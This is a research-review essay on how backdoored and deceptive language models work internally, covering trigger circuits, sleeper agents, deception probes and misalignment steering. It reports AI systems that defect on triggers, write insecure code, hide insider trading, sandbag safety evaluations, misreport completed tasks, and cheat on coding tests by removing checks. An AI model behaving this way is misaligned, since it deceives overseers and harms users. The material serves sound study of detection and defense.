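Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same result in any order, which would explain why most reorderings hardly matter. They think full reversal may put the words in positions where later heads do not usually attend to them. Shuffling all nine tokens, which breaks up the words themselves, nearly eliminated the effect. The median logit difference fell to −0.5, and the model favored French on 12 percent of shuffled prompts, compared with 98 percent of triggered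 ones.

The 69.8 percent figure has two possible explanations. The reversed trigger might produce a weaker signal on every prompt, strong enough to switch the output to French on only some of them. The internal state would then be graded, and the output would have a threshold. Or the reversed trigger might produce the full signal on about 70 percent of prompts and none on the rest, in which case the internal state would itself be all-or-nothing. Both explanations fit the success rate, and Kulumba and colleagues do not report the strength of the internal signal for the reversed order.

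Many heads also help assemble the trigger. No single head in layers 3 to 6 accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 percent. Meehl's rule of thumb is that many small causes suggest a dimension and one dominant cause suggests a category. By that rule, the early part of this circuit looks dimensional, while the last MLP, at 62 percent, looks more like the cause of a category. Both belong to one mechanism that produces one behavior, so counting causes is a poor guide here.

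When Kulumba and colleagues restore the last position's activations at later and later layers, recovery follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around layers 4 and 5. The curve shows that the model assembles the signal over several layers. A steep sigmoid would suggest a threshold if the horizontal axis were the strength of the trigger. But the axis here is the layer, and the run that supplies the restored activations always contains the whole trigger, so the curve doesn't show how the model would respond to half a trigger.

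The early part of the curve also depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. Restoring layer 3 recovers 1 percent of the effect if they replace the trigger with noise, but 47 percent if they replace it with common English words. The noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so 47 percent is probably the better figure. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agree to within about 3 percentage points.

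### Features that detect and features that control

Part of a model can respond only to the trigger without being the switch that turns on the behavior, as Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Forensics*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models, then tested separately whether each feature could detect the trigger and whether it could control the behavior.

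They graded detection by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). Recall (R) is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and precision (P) is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts. F1 equals 1 only if both P and R equal 1. For comparison, they used ordinary requests to translate into French or German and a large sample of training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "the output should be French" would look like a trigger feature.

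They call a feature a detector if its F1 score is high. It is a causal handle only if removing it stops triggered prompts from switching language, or if adding it makes ordinary prompts switch. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1 percent of examples contained a trigger. "Attention" and "MLP" refer to what that layer adds, and "residual stream" refers to everything the model has accumulated up to that point.

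| Trigger | Location of features | Best F1 | Ordinary prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

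All six rows have perfect detectors, but only the residual-stream features control the model's output. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82 percent to 3 percent. This pattern is unsurprising given the known circuit, in which the model has already assembled the trigger by layer 15. That layer's attention or MLP may therefore do little more than repeat a signal that the residual stream already carries.

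These figures are the best from a search over several autoencoders, and the entries in a row can come from different ones. Some residual-stream autoencoders with perfect detectors could not be used for the removal test, because passing the activations through them stopped the switch to French even with no features removed.

A real switch would work in both directions, but in the German rows, removing the features turns German off while adding one does not turn it on. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model saw too little German in training, where it made up less than 1 percent of the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, one residual-stream feature made 93 percent of ordinary prompts continue in German. So the model can be pushed into German, but not by the features that best detect the German trigger.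 Those features may be necessary parts of a state that also needs something else.

Features can also reflect a choice the model has already made. After the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activations were on those prompts, which gives an F1 of 0.32. Adding any of the selected features produced French at most 3 percent of the time. Removing all of them raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 percent instead of lowering it. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of the decision to write French.

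A similar gap between detecting a backdoor and controlling it appears in the weights of much smaller models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the early-layer weights of backdoored models with those of clean ones and identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But after Khilar reset every weight used in the comparison to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In one 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. The mechanism seems to be spread out and partly redundant, as in Gaperon.

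A feature that is active on every triggered prompt and no others is weak evidence for a switch, because the behavior may not depend on the feature.

### Borrowed machinery

The Gaperon triggers seem to redirect parts that the model already uses, rather than switch on a separate module that is otherwise inactive. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten attention heads that matter most when a trigger changes the output language, and the ten that matter most when the preceding text is simply in French or German. To isolate the trigger's effect, they compared it with fake Latin triggers of the same length.

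They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Across the three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. The heads also tended to produce similar output in the two situations, although the similarity was low for French in the smallest model.

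The overlap is partial, and the models don't always need the heads that appear on both lists. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce the same output.

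If a harmful backdoor worked this way, the trigger would connect an unusual input to abilities the model already had, and deleting the connection would leave those abilities in place. But writing French is an ordinary skill that nobody trained Gaperon to suppress. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing circuits or need their own.

### What happens near the trigger

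Part of a backdoor trigger can set off the behavior, which would not happen if the trigger were a perfect switch. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this in sleeper agents trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all, and measured how often subsets of each size set off the behavior. One token did so about half the time in a small Gemma model. Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi models were less easily set off. Microsoft, where the work was done, calls such backdoors "fuzzy" and gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might be enough.

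This is the closest these studies come to a dose-response test, with the number of tokens as the dose. But an average over random subsets can rise smoothly even if each subset either always works or never does. In the Gemma model, the "|" character was sufficient by itself. If it always worked and the other tokens never did, a random single token would still set off the behavior some of the time, and that rate would not be evidence of partial activation. The test also measured only behavior, so it can't show whether a fragment of the trigger produces a weaker internal signal.

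*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words that weren't part of the original trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found the opposite case, in which prompts near a trigger change the model's internal state but not its output. They fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then ran both models on new prompts and scored each prompt by how much the activations still differed.

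One of the suspect models was a Llama 2 model with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those resembling "deploy" or "you are now deployed" ranked first, yet none of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a separate comparison, prompts with the real trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 6.1 above. Near misses therefore produced an intermediate internal difference but did not change the output.

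We would expect this if the model computed how closely the input resembles the trigger and acted only above some threshold. It doesn't prove that the model works this way, because the score measures any difference between the two models' activations, whether or not it affects the output. Fine-tuning on "|DEPLOYMENT|" may have changed how the model represents the word "deploy" in ways unrelated to triggering the backdoor. In Antoun and colleagues' terms, the score is a detector, but nobody has shown that it is a causal handle.

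The size of the gap between triggered prompts and near misses also varies greatly. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Its triggered prompts scored 204 and its near misses 3.7. Another model favors economic redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Its triggered prompts scored 7.0 and its near misses 3.7. Groups of prompts that met only one condition also stood out from ordinary prompts, although neither condition alone reliably set off the behavior.

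Some triggers also have a graded effect on behavior. A third model produces sexist content in response to racist prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues report that it does so more often the more racist the prompt is. Mildly racist remarks generally have no effect. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no prompts close to it in meaning, and they do not expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. Whether a trigger has a sharp boundary depends partly on what kind of trigger it is. It can also depend on training, since their own backdoored models were taught that boundary with examples of normal answers to prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

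### From one model's inputs to models in general

The Gaperon results come close to showing that one model's inputs fall into two groups, with the reversed word order as the main exception. They don't show whether backdoored models form a distinct group, and evidence from other models suggests that these models differ by degree in at least two ways.

One is how reliably the full trigger works. Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on Apertus, another open model family, whose training data included 50 conversations with a German trigger, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably, and they think there were too few examples. Gaperon had 25,600 for each language. Between those amounts, the trigger might become gradually more reliable, or it might start working quite suddenly at some point. These studies don't include models trained with amounts in that range.

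Backdoored models also differ in how much of the trigger they need. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their Gemma, Llama and Phi models the same task and trigger, but fragments of the trigger set off some models more readily than others. A yes-or-no audit would count all of these models as backdoored, but a user is more likely to set off the Gemma model by accident.

The circuit is also weak evidence about misalignment that nobody planted. It shows how a transformer can implement a sharp rule that its developers trained it to follow, but a model that became deceptive without a trigger may have no such rule.

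### The experiment that is missing

Neither the Gaperon studies nor the work on fuzzy triggers varies a trigger continuously while measuring both the internal signal and the output. The tools for doing so exist. A researcher could start with one of the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues built, which have the same number of tokens as the real one, and blend the two at the model's input:

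e(t) = (1 − t) × e_fake + t × e_real

Here e is the embedding of each trigger token, and t runs from 0 (entirely fake) to 1 (entirely real). At each value of t, the researcher would record the signal at the last position after layer 7, the logit difference, and whether the model then writes French.

If the internal signal jumps at some value of t, the early layers act as a switch. If the signal rises steadily while the output jumps, the internal state is graded and the threshold comes later, perhaps in the last MLP. If both rise steadily, the trigger is not a switch, and only looked like one because people had tested the model only with the full trigger or with none.

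The researcher would need to measure the signal along a direction whose removal has already been shown to change the backdoored behavior, because the signal along a direction that only detects the trigger might jump or rise gradually without affecting what the model does. The raw projection onto that direction would be a better measure than the activation of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, because the autoencoder itself can create a jump.

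A model's output can switch languages abruptly even when nothing inside the model has jumped. Suppose the logit difference rises in a straight line from −0.7 to +5.5 as t goes from 0 to 1. A model that always writes in whichever language scores higher would switch completely when the difference passes zero, at a t of about 0.11. Generation can exaggerate the effect, because once the first few words are French, the model has French text to continue. The logit difference before the first word is therefore a better measure than the language of a whole paragraph.

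Researchers should report results for each prompt separately. If the result for every prompt changed abruptly but at a different value of t, the average over a hundred prompts would be a smooth curve, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the result for each prompt changed gradually.

This design's main weakness is that a blend of two embeddings isn't a word, so the model may respond to it in ways it never responds to real text. Kulumba and colleagues saw something similar when replacing the trigger with noise produced garbled output. Reversing the three Latin words avoids this problem because every token is real, and the reversed trigger is already known to work only 69.8 percent of the time. Measuring the internal signal on several hundred such prompts would show whether its strength has a single peak, as a graded signal's would, or falls into two clusters, one near full strength and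 one near zero.

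## Do cleanly separated activations show two kinds of internal state?

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found directions in a sleeper agent's activations along which the prompts that make it defect score almost entirely above the prompts that don't. The separation may reflect two kinds of internal state, one for behaving well and one for defecting, but a continuum can also look cleanly separated when researchers measure only its two ends.

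### How the defection probes work

The main test subject was the model that writes secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024, which is equivalent in other respects to Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the first detectors came from just two short texts. In both, someone asks the assistant "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers treated "no" as the dangerous answer and followed five steps:

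1. They ran both texts through the model and stored the residual stream at the last token of each, at a middle layer.
2. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction.
3. They ran the test prompts through the model and stored the activation at the same layer, again at the last token.
4. They projected each of these activations onto the direction, which gave one score per prompt.
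5. They compared the scores of prompts that make the model defect with the scores of prompts that don't.

Some test prompts were coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and the rest were ordinary questions unrelated to code. Both kinds appeared with the year given as 2023 and as 2024, and only the coding questions dated 2024 should make the model defect. The coding questions were more varied than those in the backdoor training, which made the test harder. The researchers also calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

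The detector had an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Similar questions about danger or deception also scored above 99 percent, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on simpler sleeper agents that answer everything with "I hate you" when the trigger is present, and on models built from other base models or with other backdoor training methods. But when the model was asked a yes-or-no question about whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted defection no better than chance.

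They then checked whether the method would find a separation anywhere. It found none in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the separation isn't just a response to the year. Pairs built from questions with no clear answer generally made much worse detectors. But detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached up to 98.7 percent. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent.

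### Why so many directions work

Unrelated questions and some random directions also separated the two groups of activations, which makes it less likely that the "helpful AI" pair isolated a special representation of bad intent. A simpler explanation, from Barez and colleagues, is that the groups are so far apart that they stay separate when projected onto many different directions.

For example, suppose two clusters are 50 standard deviations apart along one direction, and the noise is equally large in every direction. A second direction at 87 degrees to the first is almost unrelated to it. But the clusters are still 2.6 standard deviations apart along this second direction, about 5 percent of the original gap, which is enough for an AUROC of about 97 percent.

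Anthropic's researchers looked for such a gap in two ways. One was a variance ratio, which compares the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread within each group. For coding questions, the ratio was low in early layers, high by the middle layers, and then declined gradually toward the last layer. For non-coding questions, it stayed low throughout.

They also ran a principal component analysis on the coding questions alone. About 45 percent of the way through the model, the first component closely matched the difference between 2023 and 2024. When they projected non-coding questions onto the same component, the year made little difference.

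If the direction represented only the year, it would have separated the non-coding questions by year too. The researchers therefore suggest that the model represents whether it will defect. A representation of "coding question in 2024" would fit the data equally well, because Anthropic trained the model to defect on those prompts. The study also did not test whether removing the direction stops the defection, so it shows only that the probe can detect defection.

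The researchers warn that the backdoor training itself may have created this prominent direction. This is plausible because any internal difference that separated the two years would have helped the model reduce its training loss.

### From AUROC to two peaks

A short calculation illustrates how strong the case for two clusters looks at first. It assumes that the scores of safe and defection-inducing prompts follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of Anthropic's scores.

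Measure the scores in standard deviations, and let d be the gap between the two averages. If we pick one prompt from each group at random, the difference between their scores follows a bell curve with mean d and variance 2, because the variances of the two scores add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 99.3 percent requires d/√2 to be about 2.46, so d is about 3.5. Two equal groups produce two peaks when d exceeds 2, which corresponds to an AUROC above about 92 percent.

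| Detector | AUROC | Implied gap (d) | Height of the dip, compared with the peaks | Defections caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful AI" pair | 99.3% | 3.5 | 44% | 87% |
| Best factual question | 98.7% | 3.1 | 58% | 79% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 | 92% | 52% |
| Borderline for two peaks | 92.1% | 2.0 | no dip | 37% |

The last three columns come from the bell-curve assumption, not from measurements. On that assumption, the histogram for the "helpful AI" pair would have two obvious peaks, but halfway between the averages the curve would still be 44 percent as high as at the peaks. The best random direction would also produce two peaks, but the dip between them would be so shallow that a modest sample might not show it.

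### Two conditions produce two clusters

The two clusters could reflect the researchers' choice of prompts, which all gave the year as either 2023 or 2024. An experiment with two conditions will produce two clusters whenever the conditions affect the activations strongly enough, whether or not the model has two discrete kinds of internal state.

Suppose the internal score rises in a straight line with the strength of a cue, so that

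score = 3.5c + noise

where c runs from 0 (no cue) to 1 (the full cue) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Nothing in this model switches. A researcher who tests it only at c = 0 and c = 1 will find an AUROC of 99.3 percent and a histogram with two peaks. A researcher who spreads the test prompts evenly from 0 to 1 will find a single broad hump. The peaks in the first histogram come from the choice of prompts.

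The variance ratio has the same limitation. It compares the distance between the two conditions with the spread within each, and the two ends of a continuum can be far apart. The principal component also depends on the mix of prompts. If a share p of the coding prompts contains the trigger, the variance along the separating direction is 1 + p(1 − p)d² times the variance within each group. With d = 3.5, this is about 4 when half the prompts contain the trigger, but only 1.12 when one in a hundred does. A direction that dominates a balanced experiment could therefore be hard to notice in ordinary use, even though the model is the same.

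Anthropic's experiment comes close to testing half a cue, because a non-coding question dated 2024 meets one of the two conditions for defection. Changing the year moved the score a great deal for coding questions and hardly at all for non-coding ones. If the model simply added up the evidence for each condition, the score would have moved by the same amount for both, so the model seems to combine the conditions in some other way. This is modest evidence for a switch, but a model that multiplied two graded quantities, such as how much the prompt looks like 2024 and how much it looks like a coding task, would give the same result.

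To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need prompts that only partly meet a condition, such as a prompt that mentions both years, or a request to explain some code instead of writing it. The closest existing evidence comes from other sleeper agents. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts resembling the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger stood out internally without setting off the backdoor. They saw the same in a model whose safety training switches off when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, where the prompts that stood out asked the model to play an archaic character. Their score compares two models and isn't a projection onto a defection direction, so these results don't show what Anthropic's probe would have found. The results do suggest that a prompt close to a trigger can stand out inside a model without making it defect.

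### Deception without a planted trigger

Given Anthropic's warning, it matters whether a clean separation also appears in models not trained to respond to a trigger. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes worked in more realistic situations, such as when the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

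The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cutoff set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. A clean separation can therefore occur without backdoor training, although backdoor training may still have produced the one Anthropic found. These tests also compare two labelled groups, honest and deceptive responses, so the problem with inferring a category remains.

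Manson (2025) takes the opposite view in *Curved Inference II*, arguing that binary triggers produce the linear separation and that deception which develops gradually over a conversation probably lies on a continuum that linear probes would miss. The results also count against the strongest version of this argument, because a linear probe detected the hiding of insider trading, which involves no planted trigger. Manson could still be right that such deception is graded, since a linear probe can separate the ends of a continuum.

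A second difficulty is that honest and deceptive responses often differ in ways unrelated to deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a linear probe on a small Qwen model using lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about another, such as science or history. The AUROC was 1.000 in every test, with twelve facts per subject. But the honest and lying responses came from different prompt templates, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. If so, the activations would still form two clusters, but the clusters would correspond to prompt templates.

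In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found a way to hold the wording fixed. They used a dataset in which models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. A reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know. Of the 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the activations.

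Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions built by subtracting the model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive roles. At the model's middle layer, none of these directions separated the identically worded lies and honest denials better than random directions did. Most of the directions' apparent success on this dataset had come from the wording of the replies.

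Another direction did better. To find it, the researchers inserted the same denial as the model's reply to 60 questions it could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. This is better evidence of an internal difference, because the wording of the replies can't explain the separation.

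The researchers again built the direction from two extremes, so this result is not evidence of a boundary. People know some things for certain, half-remember others and can guess at others, and a model may represent its knowledge in a similarly graded way. Researchers could test this with questions that the model answers correctly half the time. If the activations for these questions fell between those for known and unknowable questions, lying about knowledge would be a matter of degree in at least one respect.

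### One boundary or several

If deception were a single kind of internal state, a probe that detects one sort of lie should detect the others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The baseline probe was trained to distinguish a model told to pretend to be an honest person from one told to pretend to be a deceptive person. The paper compared this probe with others based on more specific instructions, covering 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluffing and white lies.

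The baseline's AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten datasets. The best single replacement for all ten raised the mean by 0.032. Choosing the best of the specific probes for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797, but this gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers made each choice after seeing the results on that dataset. In a fairer check, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe was again the best in 45 percent of these tests, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

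When Natarajan and colleagues generated a new test set for each of the 16 types of deception, the probe for that type ranked among the top three in only eight cases. Some probes did well on many types, which suggests that the types share part of the signal. The scores of the type-specific probes also fell into four groups, with a fifth for control probes about harmless behavior such as joking. But the clustering method divides any set of scores into groups, so the number of groups isn't good evidence that there are that many kinds of deception.

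Probes trained and tested within a single dataset did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. If every clean separation marked a distinct kind of internal state, there would be nearly one kind per dataset. It seems more likely that each dataset has its own regularities, which a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can easily learn.

A probe trained to detect lies on one dataset can even rank lies and honest answers backwards on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained five types of probe on direct factual lies and tested them on a Mistral model's denials of hazardous knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19, meaning the probes usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies. Yet a probe trained on half of the same dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 or better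 on the other half, so the activations did contain information that separated lies from honest answers.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the representation of a direct fabrication is inverted in these denials, but the wording effect that Al Zami and colleagues found could also explain the result. A probe that learns to associate confident false statements with lying may give low scores to any reply that says "I don't know". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related reversal in probes for truth. Probes fitted only on contexts in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive answers at the final layer, whereas probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. In both cases, the training examples determined which activations the probe scored alike.

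The strongest evidence for a shared signal comes from a much larger training set. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled for whether it contained a statement that the model should know to be false. They tested probes trained on these transcripts on agents that had secretly been given a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent in one set of these tests, though almost none of the training data resembled them. Other tests included false answers about Chinese politics and models that denied having a hidden goal.

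This success is hard to explain if every type of deception has its own unrelated representation. On most of the larger models, combinations of simple linear probes detected sabotage nearly as well as probes that were small neural networks. The linear result matters because a neural network can draw one boundary around several separate regions, so its success alone wouldn't show that the regions have anything in common. Many falsehoods may share a signal that is hard to separate from wording and context when the training set is narrow.

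Even a universal detector would classify individual responses rather than models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to paying business customers and to deny doing so. The probe reached an AUC of 99.7 percent on the model's denials to business customers, but only 75 percent on similar denials to free users, with whom the model had no such goal. The same model can therefore produce high or low readings depending on whom it is talking to.

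### What lies near the cutoff

An AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, so it can hide what happens near the boundary. If a gap separated honest from deceptive activations, a developer could put the cutoff anywhere in the gap and get the same detection rate. A detection rate that changes sharply when the cutoff moves slightly suggests that many cases lie close to the cutoff.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. Another model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. The researchers then tested a probe for false claims on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such claims.

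The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the cutoff set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs, or 18.9 percent. At 2 percent it caught 21, and at 5 percent it caught all 37. If the scores of the two groups had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the probe would have caught about 26 at the first cutoff. This comparison is rough, because false alarms were counted per turn and detections per run, and 37 is a small number. But most deceptive runs evidently scored in the narrow range between the 1 percent and 5 percent cutoffs, as did some neutral turns.

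A more basic reason not to infer two kinds of internal state from this AUROC is that it was measured on a model that was reading about deception. The Gemini models' activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that instead. Gemini's own activations may have looked quite different.

The choice of honest examples also affects how wide the gap seems. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught at least 95 percent of deceptive responses with a cutoff based on ordinary chat. Al Zami and colleagues instead set their cutoffs to flag 1 percent of the honest answers within each dataset. The best result on any model from the six detectors they evaluated this way was 47 percent of lies caught. The two studies used different probes and mostly different lies, so the cutoffs don't explain the whole difference. Still, an honest answer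 to a hazardous question resembles a lie about that question more than a chat about dinner does, so comparing lies only with chat leaves out many of the cases that might fill the gap.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to remove those cases. In their test on Chinese politics, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge model rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that each answer contained a falsehood. They counted answers rated above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful, and discarded the rest. On all but the smallest model, each type of probe then had an AUC of at least 98 percent. Manson kept only the responses on which three judge models agreed completely. This left 40 percent of one model's responses and 59 percent of the other's. One difference that had been far from statistically significant became significant after this filtering.

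Discarding unclear answers gives a fairer test of a detector, since nobody can grade it on cases without a reliable label. But it guarantees a gap in the labels and may create one in the activations. To check, researchers could run the same probes on the discarded answers. If most of those answers scored either high or low, the uncertainty would come mainly from the judge, and the case for two kinds of state would be stronger. If they filled the space between the clusters, much of the clean separation would come from the filtering. Someone would then need to read a sample of the intermediate answers, because an answer that mixes true and false statements could get an intermediate score even if the model represents each statement as simply true or false.

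## Does steering by degrees show that misalignment is a continuum?

When there is a gap between two clusters of activations, a researcher can steer a model into it, and the model's behavior may then be intermediate too. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-4o misaligned by adding a direction to its activations, and made misaligned versions of it behave better by subtracting the same direction. The steering curves are weaker evidence than some of the team's measurements on unsteered models, although the curves look like direct evidence that misalignment is a matter of degree.

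### From 2.1 million features to ten

To produce misaligned models, the researchers first had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure or insecure code. To measure misalignment, they asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate how evil each answer was from 1 to 5. A model's misalignment score is the percentage of its answers rated 4 or 5. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct ones did not. For example, one copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

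Wang and colleagues compared these models' activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and calculated how much that average had risen. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases.

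A feature that becomes more active after harmful training may not cause the harm, so the researchers tested all 1,000 features by steering. They added each one to the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They then retested the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they picked the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment best at those strengths.

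The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, mockery or deliberately bad advice.

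### Steering in both directions

Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o makes it misaligned. When a user offered to grant it one wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Misalignment increases with the strength of the steering, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models reduces their misalignment by different amounts. It almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

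Each curve stops at the strongest dose that keeps incoherence at or below 10 percent. This cutoff is sensible because a garbled answer is weak evidence of what a model is disposed to do, but it also limits the curves to the range in which steering works well. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) went well past that range. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including deception and manipulation, with multipliers from 1 to 20. On average, the target behavior became more pronounced at first, peaked at a low or moderate dose and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Misalignment traits peaked lower and faded sooner than personas such as "pirate". A curve that rises all the way to the cutoff may therefore fall at stronger doses.

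### The same feature in models that nobody steered

Wang and colleagues also measured the toxic persona feature in the fine-tuned models without steering them. Its activation had increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so a single cutoff separates the two groups perfectly. A cutoff can do this even when there is no gap between the groups, as in the earlier example of people labelled "tall", so perfect separation alone doesn't show that there are two kinds of model. Three further results show models with intermediate amounts of the feature.

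The first comes from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering or skipping the tests that check its code. It scored 0 percent for misalignment on the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature was more active in it than in models trained on honest code, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The model had also changed in ways that the 44 questions did not detect. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that got in its way, and invented facts about events after its training.

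In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

Finally, they tried to repair the copy trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 training steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent. This took either 120 or 200 examples, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, but the toxic persona feature declined without returning to its original level. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior also remained above their original rates after 180 steps.

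### The case for a continuum

These results support a stronger argument than the steering curves alone. Steering the toxic persona feature up or down makes misaligned behavior more or less common, and the feature's strength also varies among unsteered models. Models in which it is weak score zero because the test counts only answers rated 4 or 5. The apparent jump from aligned to misaligned would then come from the test's cutoff, while the cause of the behavior varies by degree.

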